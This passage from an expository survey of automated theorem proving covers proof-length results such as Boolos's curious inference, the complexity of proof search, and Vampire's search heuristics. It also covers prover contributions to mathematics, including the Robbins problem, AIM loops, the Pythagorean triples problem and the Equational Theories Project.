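2. f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))
3. f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x) then D(s(x)).

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), with 5 written as s(s(s(s(1)))). The only premises about D are that it is true of 1 and that, if it is true of a number, it is true of the next, so it is true of every positive whole number. The difficulty is the size of f(5, 5). By premises 1 and 2, f(1, x) is 2x. By premise 3, f(2, x) is then 2^x and f(3, x) is a tower of x 2s, so f(3, 4) is already 65,536. f(4, 4) is a tower of 65,536 2s, and f(5, 5) is much larger still.

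The obvious first-order proof expands f(5, 5) into a string of s's followed by 1, then applies premise 5 once for each s. Boolos proved that no first-order proof is short. In the system of Benson Mates's standard textbook *Elementary Logic*, every derivation has at least f(4, 4) symbols. Ketland (2025), in *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*, quotes Boolos's comment that writing out such a derivation is "well beyond the bounds of physical possibility".

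Allowing first-order lemmas does not shorten the proof enough to make it practical. Removing them lengthens a proof by a tower of exponentials at most about as tall as the original proof is long. Even a proof of f(4, 4) symbols would therefore expand only to something like f(4, 5), far short of the f(5, 5) steps that a cut-free proof needs.

Second-order logic adds quantifiers over properties, together with a comprehension principle, by which any condition one can write down defines a property. Call a property inductive if it is true of 1 and passes from each number to the next, and let N be the collection of things that have every inductive property. N contains 1, and it contains s(x) whenever it contains x. The key lemma is that if n and x are in N, so is f(n, x):

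- For n = 1, f(1, 1) is s(1), which is in N, and each increase in x only adds two more s's.
- Suppose the lemma is true for n and every x in N. For s(n), the value at x = 1 is again s(1). If f(s(n), x) is in N, then f(s(n), s(x)) is f(n, something in N), which is in N by supposition.

Since 5 is in N, f(5, 5) is too. D is an inductive property, so everything in N has it, and D(f(5, 5)) follows. The proof never requires computing f(5, 5). Ketland notes that the full second-order version fills less than a page.

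Boolos's five premises alone allow no short first-order proof, but adding the axioms of set theory makes one possible. Those axioms are themselves first-order, and they supply sets that can take the place of N. The example therefore does not show that first-order provers are useless for mathematics.

In 1936 Kurt Gödel announced that some proofs become much shorter when one moves from arithmetic of one order to the next, which lets one quantify over properties, then over properties of properties. For any computable function f, some theorem has a proof of length n in the higher order but none of length f(n) or less in the lower. Gödel never published a proof. Buss reports that Andrzej Mostowski proved the version that counts symbols, as did Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski later.

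### What the provers had to be told

Could a machine find Boolos's short proof? Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the inference to higher-order provers, programs whose logic allows quantifiers over properties. Without help, none of them solved it. The researchers then added two definitions:

- *ind*: a property is *ind* if it is true of 1 and passes from each number to the next.
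- *p*: p(x, y) means that f(x, y) has every property that is *ind*.

With these definitions and a limit of 300 seconds, the prover E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, Zipperposition in 85.7 and Leo-III in 231. E's proof had 45 inferences. The provers found the lemmas themselves, including the main one, that if p(x, y) implies p(x, s(y)) for every y, then p(s(x), y) implies p(s(x), s(y)) for every y. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, E needed only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, but the other provers failed.

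Benzmüller and colleagues attribute the provers' failures without help to how provers are designed. Higher-order provers inherited a strong preference for cut-free search from first-order ones, so they had no good way to introduce a new concept such as p. Once they were given the definition, the same search found the lemmas. *Automation of Boolos’ Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to external provers. Sledgehammer timed out on the bare inference but succeeded once it had one or two definitions.

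The researchers call their definitions "shorthand notations", which understates their importance. The definition of p draws attention to whether f leads out of the smallest inductive collection, and Boolos's proof depends on this. Benzmüller and colleagues reasonably suggest that a program could routinely produce definitions of this form whenever a problem contains a recursively defined function like f, but they left this to future work. The experiments therefore show that, on one well-known problem, the provers could complete the proof once they were given the right concept.

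### Is there a proof of at most n symbols?

Most of what is known about the difficulty of finding short proofs depends on unproved assumptions, unlike the theorems above about length.

Unlike provability in general, the question of whether a formula F has a proof of at most n symbols is decidable, because an exhaustive search can stop at length n. The issue is whether some method is much faster than exhaustive search.

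Computer scientists call a method fast if the number of steps it takes is at most a polynomial in the length of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check fast. The bounded proof question is in NP when n is written in the input as n strokes, because the proof itself is the certificate. Limiting the number of lines instead of symbols can make the question impossible for any program to decide, because a line can be of any length. *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (2000) notes that this happens for one formalisation of first-order logic, where no program can decide whether a formula has a proof of at most k lines.

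A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of whether some assignment of true and false to its letters makes a propositional formula true. To show that the bounded proof question is NP-complete too, it is enough to translate satisfiability into it. Take a propositional formula G with letters p₁ to pₖ, and replace each letter pᵢ by T(xᵢ). Then form this first-order sentence:

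If T(a) and not T(b), then there exist x₁, ..., xₖ such that G(T(x₁), ..., T(xₖ)).

If some assignment makes G true, the sentence has a short proof. The proof substitutes a for each letter the assignment makes true and b for each letter it makes false, then evaluates G one connective at a time. If no assignment makes G true, the sentence is false in any interpretation where T(a) is true and T(b) is false, so by soundness it has no proof of any length. If n is a suitable polynomial in the length of G, the answer to the bounded proof question is therefore "yes" exactly when G is satisfiable.

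Whether P equals NP is an open problem. Most computer scientists expect that they differ, in which case no method answers the bounded proof question fast on every input. A stronger conjecture is that some "no" answers to problems in NP have no quickly checkable certificates (NP ≠ coNP). If so, then for any fixed polynomial, every standard proof system for propositional logic has infinitely many theorems whose shortest proofs are longer than that polynomial in the theorem's length. Haken proved this lower bound for resolution without assuming any conjecture.

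### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Gödel asked about bounded proof search before anyone had defined P or NP. In a letter to John von Neumann dated 20 March 1956, Gödel (1956) considered a machine that decides whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. He asked how fast φ(n) grows, where φ(n) is the number of steps the best such machine needs on the hardest formula.

Let φ(n) be the number of steps the best possible machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of length n. Gödel wrote that if φ(n) grew only like kn or kn², the consequences would be of the greatest importance, because a machine could replace "the mental work of a mathematician concerning Yes-or-No questions", apart from setting up the axioms. A mathematician could choose n so large that if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem. Church's and Turing's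 undecidability results would still hold, because the machine would not decide whether a longer proof exists.

Gödel thought such slow growth quite possible because the argument for undecidability seemed to yield only the lower bound kn, and because mathematicians had found methods for other finite problems that reduced the number of steps just as much compared with trial and error. One such problem was finding out whether a number leaves the same remainder as some square on division by a given prime. Gödel wondered whether the same could be done for testing whether a number is prime. Primality testing has since been shown to be in P, so a fast method does exist.

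The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart, in *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, considers its question the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. If φ(n) grew like kn², P would equal NP. P = NP would in turn make φ(n) a polynomial, but that polynomial might be n^100, which is too large to be useful. Buss proved the lower bound that Gödel had stated, that the time must grow at least in proportion to n. Nobody has ruled out any growth rate between that bound and exhaustive search without a further assumption, though Buss takes the evident difficulty of mathematics as a reason to doubt Gödel's optimism.

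### Automating resolution

The bounded proof question concerns the best method over all formulas with proofs up to a given length. We can also ask about a single proof system, allowing the search more time when the shortest proof is long. Let r be the size of a contradictory set of clauses and s the length of its shortest resolution refutation. A program automates resolution if it always finds a refutation in time polynomial in r + s. Such a program may take very long on the pigeonhole clauses, whose shortest refutations are long, but it must be fast whenever a short refutation exists.

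Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that there is no such program unless P = NP. Their proof starts from a propositional formula F and writes a new set of clauses to express "F has a resolution refutation of s lines", for a suitable s. There are two cases:

- If F is satisfiable, it has no refutation, and a short argument refutes the new clauses. Take an assignment that makes F true and go down the supposed refutation line by line. Each line must contain something true, but the last line is the empty clause.
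- If F is unsatisfiable, refuting the new clauses would amount to proving that F has no refutation of s lines. That is a lower bound like Haken's, and one would expect resolution to need very long proofs of such bounds.

Atserias and Müller could not prove the second expectation for these clauses, so they proved it for a harder variant. If the variant has size r, it has a refutation shorter than r^c when F is satisfiable, and none of length 2^(r^(1/d)) or less when F is unsatisfiable, where c can be close to 1 and d close to 2. A program that automated resolution could therefore decide whether F is satisfiable by running on the variant for a polynomial number of steps. F would be satisfiable if the program found a refutation in that time, and unsatisfiable if it did not.

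The theorem needs the assumption that P ≠ NP, because if P = NP then a program can automate resolution. Under stronger assumptions about NP, the same construction also rules out programs that are somewhat slower than polynomial. It does not rule out improvements on exhaustive search, and some exist. If a set of three-part clauses with n letters has a refutation of length s, a known algorithm finds one in time n^(O(√(n log s))). When s is not too large, this is far less than the roughly 2^n steps needed to try every assignment. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often the problems people care about are this hard.

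Switching to a system with shorter proofs does not remove the difficulty. Textbook propositional logic, which allows cuts on any propositional statement, has polynomial-length proofs of the pigeonhole principle. Atserias and Müller recount that Maria Luisa Bonet and colleagues had already shown that no program can automate this system if the Diffie-Hellman key exchange, a common way to agree on a secret key over an open line, is secure. Jan Krajíček and Pudlák had shown the same for a version that also allows new names for compound statements, assuming RSA encryption is secure. Both assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP.

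## Heuristics that shorten the search, often by giving up completeness

Despite the theorems about the worst case, developers can still make provers fast on the problems that people bring to them. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) lists E, iProver, SPASS and Vampire among the most successful provers for first-order logic. All four are saturation provers, but they skip many of the steps that Robinson's plain procedure would take and discard many of the clauses they derive. Some of these shortcuts provably keep completeness, but others give it up.

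### The given-clause loop

Kovács and Voronkov, in *First-Order Theorem Proving and VAMPIRE*, explain Vampire with the exercise that Argonne's team had solved early on: a group is commutative if the square of every element is the identity. With 1 for the identity, and a and b for two elements that supposedly do not commute, the prover starts from five clauses:

1. 1·x = x
2. x⁻¹·x = 1
3. (x·y)·z = x·(y·z)
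4. x·x = 1
5. a·b ≠ b·a

Instead of combining every pair in rounds, a modern prover handles one clause at a time and keeps two sets. The passive set holds clauses that are waiting their turn, which at the start means all five. The active set, empty at the start, holds clauses that have had their turn. The prover then repeats a loop:

- Pick one passive clause, called the given clause, and move it to the active set.
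- Take every permitted step between it and the active clauses.
- Simplify the results, discard the useless ones and add the rest to the passive set.

The loop stops when it derives the empty clause, when the passive set is empty, or when time runs out. *BliStrTune* (2016) traces the loop to Otter, an Argonne prover of the late 1980s.

The main decision is which clause to pick next. For the group exercise, Vampire picked 14 clauses, generated 194 and finished in seven milliseconds. Its proof uses 26 of the 203 formulas it numbered during the search. On harder problems, when the prover stops, the clauses it has picked (the active ones) often number less than 1 per cent of those it has derived but not yet picked (the passive ones).

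### Steps and clauses that a prover can safely drop

Resolution has no special treatment of equality. It needs extra axioms, such as "if x = y and y = z then x = z", and these combine with nearly everything. Superposition, which Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger developed around 1990, builds equality into the rules. It uses an equation to replace one side by the other inside another clause, after unification. With it, a refutation of the five clauses takes six more lines:

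6. x·(x·y) = y. (From 3 and 4, then 1.)
7. x·1 = x. (From 6 and 4.)
8. x·(y·(x·y)) = 1. (From 3 and 4.)
9. y·(x·y) = x. (From 6 and 8, then 7.)
10. y·x = x·y. (From 6 and 9.)
11. The empty clause. (From 5 and 10.)

To get line 6, the prover starts with (x·x)·y = x·(x·y), an instance of clause 3. Clause 4 turns x·x into 1, and clause 1 turns 1·y into y.

A term ordering determines the direction in which the prover may use an equation. It ranks expressions, roughly by their number of symbols, so that no series of ever smaller expressions goes on forever. The prover never replaces an expression with a larger one. For example, Equation 6 only shortens expressions when used from left to right. Without the ordering, the prover could also use it from right to left, turning b into x·(x·b) for any x and then expanding the result in the same way, without end. In clauses with several parts, the prover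 can also restrict its steps to some of the parts, such as a single negated one, and still find every proof.

The ordering also determines which clauses the prover may delete. A clause is redundant if it follows from smaller clauses that are already present. Roughly speaking, a refutation that used the redundant clause could use the smaller ones instead, and because the ordering has no endless descents, such replacements come to an end. No program can recognise every redundant clause, so provers rely on cheap tests:

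- Subsumption, which Robinson already had, deletes a clause that a more general one covers. Equation 6 covers a·(a·b) = b, for instance.
- Rewriting replaces a clause by a simpler version. Once the prover has y = x·(x·y), it drops the 1·y = x·(x·y) from which that equation came.
- Tautology deletion removes clauses that are true in any case, such as x = x.

In the group exercise, Vampire dropped 65 new clauses because existing clauses already covered them and another 20 because they simplified to trivial equations. Only 19 clauses remained at the end.

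AVATAR, which Voronkov introduced in 2014, splits clauses whose parts share no variables. Suppose clause 4 were the weaker "x·x = 1, or y = z", meaning that either every element squares to 1 or the group has only one element. Without splitting, the prover would have to carry "or y = z" through the whole derivation. AVATAR gives each part a propositional letter, p and q, and passes "p or q" to a SAT solver, a program for the satisfiability problem. If the solver picks p, the prover works with x·x = 1 alone until it reaches the contradiction above. It then reports that p is impossible, the solver switches to q, and y = z contradicts clause 5 immediately. No choice remains, so the proof is finished. Davis, Logemann and Loveland's splitting rule did the same for clauses without variables. AVATAR can also keep completeness, as long as the prover does not postpone any clause forever while the solver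 keeps changing its choice.

### Fairness

A prover that makes only safe deletions can still miss a proof if it postpones a necessary step forever. A search is fair if the prover eventually takes every permitted step between clauses that stay in the search for good. Kovács and Voronkov give the theorem that a fair search with superposition reaches the empty clause exactly when the input is contradictory, even if it deletes redundant clauses on the way.

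A prover that always picks the newest clause is unfair. Given the clauses about 0 and its successors, it could derive one number after another and never return to its other clauses. Picking the oldest clause first is fair, because any clause has only finitely many older ones ahead of it, but the search then resembles Robinson's rounds. Short clauses are usually more useful, since they tend to be more general and are closer to the empty clause. Vampire therefore keeps one queue ordered by age and another by weight, which is normally the number of symbols, and alternates between them in a fixed ratio. At 2:3, it takes two of every five clauses by age and three by weight.

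Any ratio that selects some clauses by age keeps the search fair, even if it selects very few that way. Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda (2024), in *Regularization in Spider-Style Strategy Discovery and Schedule Construction*, tried random settings of Vampire, with ratios as low as 1:1,024. At that ratio, a heavy clause with 1,000 older ones ahead of it may wait for about a million selections, so users are unlikely to benefit from the completeness theorem even though it still applies.

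### Set of support

A prover can also lose completeness by combining two search restrictions that are each harmless alone. The set of support strategy, which Argonne's team published in 1965, forbids steps between two axioms. Every step must use the negated conjecture or something derived from it, which keeps the prover from deriving general consequences of the axioms. With plain resolution, this strategy preserves completeness if the axioms are consistent.

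Combined with a term ordering, the set-of-support strategy can lose every proof. In the group exercise, suppose only clause 5, a·b ≠ b·a, is in the set of support. The prover may use the other equations only from the larger side to the smaller, and their larger sides, 1·x, x⁻¹·x, (x·y)·z and x·x, match nothing in clause 5. No step is possible, so the search ends immediately without a proof. The refutation above began by combining clauses 3 and 4, which the strategy forbids.

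Vampire still offers set of support as an option because it often helps. When a run with an incomplete setting ends without a contradiction, the prover reports "unknown" rather than reporting that no proof exists.

### Discarding clauses for lack of time

Riazanov and Voronkov (2001), in *Adaptive Saturation-Based Reasoning*, started from the fact that most users need a proof within a fixed time. They wrote that provers under a time limit can do much better with algorithms "other than the ordinary complete ones". Their limited resource strategy measures how long Vampire spends on each given clause and estimates how many more it can process before the deadline. If ten seconds remain, Vampire processes 100 given clauses a second and 50,000 are waiting, it will reach at most 1,000 of them. It therefore sets a weight limit that discards most of the others, and adjusts the limit as its pace changes.

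The prover would probably never have reached the discarded clauses, but keeping them would slow it down. In Otter's version of the loop, the prover compares each new clause with all the waiting ones to see whether either simplifies the other, so it slows as the number of waiting clauses grows. Kovács and Voronkov know of cases in which Vampire finds a proof under a time limit of less than 5 per cent of the time it needs without one.

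Unlike a redundant clause, an unreachable clause may be essential to the only proof. But a prover with a deadline has already lost its guarantee of completeness, so it gives up little more by discarding clauses it will not reach in time. The limited resource strategy's gain over complete methods is also smaller than the 5 per cent figure suggests. Kovács and Voronkov rank it first among Vampire's three versions of the loop, closely followed by one named after the prover Discount, which leaves the waiting clauses out of the comparisons and can remain complete. Otter's version was generally the weakest.

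### Running many strategies in turn

Prover developers call one full choice of a prover's settings a strategy. Vampire has more than 200 options, and *The Vampire Diary* (Bártek, Bhayat and colleagues, 2025) describes the prover's behaviour as so chaotic that even experts' hunches about settings often fail. The paper advises users against running a single proof attempt. Vampire comes with schedules, which run many strategies one after another or in parallel, each for a short time.

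Dividing the available time among several strategies had its first prominent success in 1997, when the prover Gandalf used the method to win a division of CASC, the annual competition for theorem provers. The method works because a single strategy gains little from extra time after a certain point, called its Peter Principle Point, whereas a different strategy may solve the problem in a second.

Bártek, Chvalovský and Suda measured the gain on 7,866 problems from the TPTP library. Their program repeatedly picked an unsolved problem, tried random settings until one worked, tuned those settings and then tested them on all the problems. With about two minutes per problem, Vampire solved:

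| Settings | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Default strategy | 4,264 |
| Schedule after 2 hours of searching for strategies | 5,403 |
| Schedule after 1 day | 6,197 |
| Schedule after 20 days | 6,449 |

The best schedule solved 51 per cent more problems than the default strategy in the same time. These figures probably overstate the gain on new problems, because the schedules were tested on the problems used to build them. The search for strategies took 20 days on 120 processor cores. Many of the 1,096 strategies it found were very weak on their own. Some of the random settings switched off resolution itself, which can help if another rule takes its place.

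*A Higher-Order Vampire (Short Paper)* (2024) reports strategies for higher-order logic that together solve 2,804 of 3,914 problems, including 50 that no prover had officially solved. In *Teaching Vampire New Tricks* (2026), a 20-day search produced 569 ordinary strategies that together solved 12,720 problems, while 244 strategies in which a trained model helped choose clauses solved 13,195.

A log from TPTP (2026) shows Vampire running a schedule of strategies on a theorem of the kind the Logic Theorist attempted: if x implies y, then if y implies not-x, then not-x. Vampire had seven processor cores and a limit of three minutes. In the first second and a half it started about thirty strategies, most of which reached their limit in under a fifth of a second. Four others, all using set of support, had no inferences left to make almost immediately and ended with the message "Refutation not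 found, incomplete strategy". The proof came after 46 seconds, from a strategy that had run for only 6.4 seconds.

One of the seven cores could run a complete strategy without a time limit while the other six ran everything else. This would easily restore the guarantee that the system eventually finds every proof, but it would use a seventh of the machine, and within three minutes it would help only if the complete strategy happened to suit the problem.

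### Better methods or faster machines

In their survey *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning*, Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues (2024) credit large gains to term orderings, choosing which parts of a clause to work on, age-weight ratios, AVATAR and indexing, which finds matching clauses quickly. All of these are compatible with completeness, so provers could improve a great deal without giving it up. But computers also became much faster over the same decades.

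Sutcliffe, Fuchs and Suttner's *Progress in Automated Theorem Proving, 1997–2001* tried to separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better programs. It compared the best available results from June 1997 and April 2001 in seven classes of problem. On problems solved at both dates, the average speed-up in each class was at most 3.75 times. Hardware contributed no more than this, because some of the speed-up came from better programs. To match the 2001 provers, the 1997 provers would have needed machines between about 9 and 12,487 times faster, depending on the class.

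The largest figure is the least reliable. It comes from a class of 111 problems about equality, of which the earlier provers solved 69 and the later ones 97. Sutcliffe and colleagues fitted an exponential curve to the earlier solution times and extended it to the 97th problem, for a predicted time of about 19 days, although the longest run in the data lasted under 15 minutes. But even the smallest figure is well above the estimated hardware gain of 1.8 for its class.

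For propositional solvers, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran the experiment directly. They gave old and new solvers 200 problems, with 15 minutes for each, on a Pentium III from 1999 and a Xeon from 2019:

| Solver | Solved on the 1999 machine | Solved on the 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
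| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better individually than old solvers on the new machine. Each group of three solved 124 problems, counting any problem that at least one of its solvers solved. Neither came near the 188 to 195 that new solvers achieved on the new machine, so better solvers and better hardware increased each other's effect. Fichte and colleagues warn that other problems or solvers might give a different result. Some new solvers may also be at a disadvantage on old machines because their developers tuned them for modern ones.

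The most important change of method, clause learning, came before 2003. Donald Knuth's modern implementation of Davis, Logemann and Loveland's older splitting method solved at most six of the 200 problems on either machine, while his implementation of clause learning solved 98 on the new one. A clause-learning solver works out why a choice led to a contradiction and records the reason as a new clause, so that it does not repeat the mistake. Storing all these clauses slows the solver down. Glucose deletes them so aggressively that Fichte and colleagues class it as incomplete, but it was still the best of the six solvers on the old machine.

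First-order provers may gain less from fast hardware than propositional solvers do. A propositional problem has finitely many assignments, so a faster machine can make it practical to finish the search. A first-order search may never end, and each round can take longer than all the earlier ones combined. The two studies do not establish this difference, because one estimates equivalent machine speeds over four years and the other counts solved problems over twenty.

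More recent records from the TPTP library suggest that progress in first-order and higher-order proving has slowed. Provers could solve 19,762 of 25,325 problems (78 per cent) in 2015 and 20,227 (80 per cent) in 2023. The test machines were similar throughout, so hardware explains little of the change. Provers solved 1,009 of the problems for the first time in those years, but the versions tested in 2023 could not solve 544 that some earlier version had solved. Most of the progress came before 2019. One possible reason it slowed is that developers were extending their provers to arithmetic and higher-order logic, which does little to help with the older kinds of problem.

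## What complete provers did contribute to mathematics

In 2024 Avigad, a mathematician who had used automated reasoning tools for more than twenty years, judged that automated reasoning had had almost no impact on mathematics, though he allowed for exceptions. One of them, a 1996 proof about Boolean algebras, was reported in the New York Times. First-order provers had also steadily produced theorems about loops and quasigroups, two kinds of algebraic structure that few mathematicians study.

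According to Avigad, these results had little influence because algebraists want to classify structures, understand them through their parts, and represent them in useful ways. That work draws on a large body of theory, whereas a first-order prover derives consequences from a short list of axioms. There was also a practical reason. Avigad asked experts who had formalised a lot of mathematics in proof assistants, and most of the best used very little automation, probably because they had to know the library thoroughly anyway.

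In *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, Avigad (2026) credits SAT solvers and similar tools with solving open problems in combinatorics, algebra, number theory and discrete geometry. But the essay counts only "a handful of notable successes" for the new technologies, including machine learning.

### The Robbins problem

A Boolean algebra is a system that obeys the laws of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define one. Two of them make + ("or") commutative and associative. The third, with n for "not", is:

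n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins soon asked whether a slightly shorter equation would do in its place:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies Robbins's equation. The problem was to show that nothing else does, and it stayed open for about sixty years.

William McCune of Argonne solved the Robbins problem in October 1996 with EQP, a prover for equations. EQP has commutativity and associativity built into its unification, so it treats the twelve ways of writing a sum of three terms as one expression. The successful run took about eight days and 30 megabytes of memory.

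*Studying Algebraic Structures using Prover9 and Mace4* (2019) points out that EQP's proof that Robbins algebras are Boolean relied on earlier reductions by Steve Winker, who had combined human reasoning with automated search. Winker had shown that a Robbins algebra must be Boolean if it meets certain simpler conditions, for instance if it contains elements c and d with c + d = c. EQP proved the remaining step, that every Robbins algebra meets such a condition.

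### Loops

A loop is like a group without the associative law. It has an identity element and a multiplication table in which every element occurs exactly once in each row and column, but (xy)z may differ from x(yz). According to *Ken Kunen* (2011), the logician Kenneth Kunen introduced to loop theory the approach of using automatic provers and also working to understand the proofs they produce. Many loop theorists have since used Otter or its successor Prover9. *Loops with squares in two nuclei* (2025) still credits Prover9 and its companion Mace4, which searches for finite examples and counterexamples.

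The most ambitious of these efforts concerns a loop's inner mappings, which measure how far it is from being associative and commutative. In an AIM loop ("abelian inner mappings"), applying any two inner mappings in either order gives the same result. Loop theorists wanted to know how complicated such a loop can be, as measured by its nilpotency class. This is the number of times one must factor out the centre, the elements that commute and associate with everything, before a single element is left. An AIM group has class at most 2. In 2004 Piroska Csörgő found an AIM loop with 128 elements and class 3, and nobody knew whether the class of AIM loops had an upper limit.

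*Loops with abelian inner mapping groups* (Kinyon, Veroff and Vojtěchovský, 2015) expresses a question about factoring out centres in a form that a first-order prover can work on. A theorem by Richard Bruck gives three families of maps that generate all the inner mappings, so six equations are enough to define an AIM loop, meaning a loop whose inner mapping group is abelian. Michael Kinyon's main conjecture, which implies that the nilpotency class of such a loop is at most 3, then amounts to seven more equations.

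Kinyon and colleagues guided Prover9's search for proofs of these equations. They would first prove a result under an extra assumption, then search again without it, giving priority to clauses that matched lines of the earlier proof. If a run failed, a script restarted it with a different term ordering and added the promising clauses found so far. Some proofs took more than 50 orderings. For one family, the LC loops, the proofs of the seven equations had between 2,191 and 2,842 steps. Kinyon and colleagues put off translating these proofs into human terms because they thought other families deserved the effort more.

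In 2023 the same group proved that every AIM loop has class at most 3. Nobody had previously known whether the class was bounded at all (*AIM Project*, 2025). Kinyon (2023), in *The Weak AIM Conjecture*, described the proof as a mix of Prover9 lemmas and "high level human reasoning". One of the lemmas had taken many years. The human part uses any two elements of an AIM loop to change its multiplication in a way that produces another AIM loop. Anything Prover9 proves about all AIM loops therefore also holds for every altered version of a given loop, which gives much more information about the original. The main conjecture is still open. Kinyon called a direct machine proof "way out of reach" and suspects that the conjecture is false in general.

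### Pythagorean triples

SAT solvers have solved some finite problems in mathematics. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for settling whether, for every n, it is possible to colour each of the numbers 1 to n red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that it is possible for n = 7,824 and impossible for n = 7,825.

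The translation into clauses gives each number a propositional letter, true for red and false for blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 becomes two clauses, "3 or 4 or 5" and "not 3, or not 4, or not 5". If a number occurs in only one triple, that triple can be left out, because one can always colour the number last. Repeating this step left 3,745 letters and 14,672 clauses.

There are about 10^2355 ways to colour 7,825 numbers, so the solver could not try them one by one. Heule and colleagues used one program to split the problem into a million cases by fixing the colours of well-chosen numbers, and then to split each case again. A clause-learning solver then solved the resulting cases. They estimated that the computation would take 300,000 processor-hours with the standard rule for choosing numbers. After they tuned the rule by hand for this problem, it took about 35,000, or two days on 800 cores.

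The proof fills almost 200 terabytes. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone can rebuild it. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a formally verified program that checked a reconstructed version in 2,608 days of processor time.

A person can follow the last step of the proof. In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 have one colour, and 625 and 7,800 have the other. Each pair forms a Pythagorean triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot be either colour. But the computation is the only known proof that every valid colouring has this feature. Heule and colleagues call such proofs, from a human point of view, "a giant heap of random information", and they left open whether a proof that people can read exists.

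Other results of this kind followed. In 2017 Heule showed that the numbers 1 to 160 can be coloured with five colours so that no solution of x + y = z is all one colour, but the numbers 1 to 161 cannot. Heule and Manfred Scheucher later proved that any 30 points in the plane, no three of them on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with none of the other points inside it. Avigad found that mathematicians think more highly of these results than of those about loops, because these results belong to a theory mathematicians already value.

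### Twenty-two million implications

In September 2024 Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project, which gave provers a huge number of small problems about magmas. A magma is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into one, with no further conditions. There are 4,694 essentially different equations that use the operation at most four times, including the commutative law xy = yx and the associative law x(yz) = (xy)z. For each pair of these equations, the project asked whether every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

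The commutative law, for instance, does not imply the associative law. A counterexample has two elements, 0 and 1, with xy equal to 0 if both x and y are 1, and 1 otherwise. The order of x and y makes no difference, but (00)1 = 11 = 0, whereas 0(01) = 01 = 1.

*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that by 14 April 2025 more than fifty contributors had settled all 22,028,942 questions of whether one of 4,694 laws implies another, with Lean proofs from which every answer follows. Counting each law as implying itself, 8,178,279 implications are true. Most follow from others, because if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Reading every law from right to left also turns one true implication into another. That left 10,657 implications that needed a direct proof. People proved a very small number of these by hand, and simple rewriting rules and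 automatic provers proved the rest. Prover9 alone can prove all the true implications. With default settings, it needs at most a second per law to prove everything the law implies, for all but four laws.

The 13,855,357 false implications needed counterexamples, which came mostly from a program that does no proof search. It enumerated all 4.3 billion multiplication tables with two to four elements in 165 processor-hours. Just 524 of these tables refute 13,632,566 implications, about 98 per cent of the false ones.

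That left 222,791 false implications. Contributors refuted most of them with families of structured examples, such as operations of the form ax + by, and with other general methods, many of which they could automate. About two dozen needed their own constructions. The hardest task was showing that x = (yy)((yx)y) does not imply x = x((xx)(xx)), which took several months. The Lean proof has about 4,000 lines.

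A complete prover is of little direct use on a false implication, since it usually searches forever, but contributors found a way to learn from failed searches. They guessed an extra property that would make a counterexample magma easier to construct, then asked a prover whether the first law and this property together implied the second law. A proof meant that no counterexample had the property. If Prover9 found nothing in 20 minutes and Vampire found nothing in about 17, they took this as evidence, though not proof, that a counterexample with the property existed. In one difficult case, this led them to an infinite magma that refuted the implication.

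The provers' input also needed care, because contributors sometimes misplaced quantifiers and got false proofs of an implication for finite magmas that they had not settled. Automatic provers were much more effective than the language models then available to the public, though some people had hoped early on that language models would write many of the proofs.

Slightly longer laws were far harder. A single law that uses division eight times is enough to define groups, and Bolan and colleagues looked for all such laws. Quick tests reduced 298,012,537 candidates to 213. Prover9 showed that 179 of these define groups, and another 21 do so at least among finite magmas. Searches of up to ten hours did not settle the other 13. Some of the proofs took 20 times as long as proving all 8,178,279 true implications of the main project together. For one law, Prover9 took several hours on a key step,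 but only 0.2 seconds after someone found the right settings.

Work on these implications continued in 2026. One of Vampire's proofs was so hard to understand that Tao challenged people to find another by any means. The specialised prover Twee found one with 137 steps. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) presents Krympa, a tool that shortens such proofs by breaking them into separately provable parts and reassembling them. The paper tests Krympa on 1,431 of the project's implications. *Lattice of 456 semigroup varieties from equations of order up to 4* (2026) extends the project to magmas that are also associative, again with Vampire proofs converted to Lean.

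### What the solved problems have in common

All these problems can be stated in a page or two. The Robbins problem has three equations, defining an AIM loop takes a couple of dozen, and each implication between magma laws has one equation as its assumption and one as its goal. The Pythagorean problem has thousands of clauses, but a 19-line program generates them all. None of the provers needed a library of earlier mathematics. Most of the problems were about equations, which suit these provers. *Rectangular loops and rectangular quasigroups*, a paper whose proofs came from Otter, observes that for this reason most new mathematics from automated reasoning had been in fields close to algebra.

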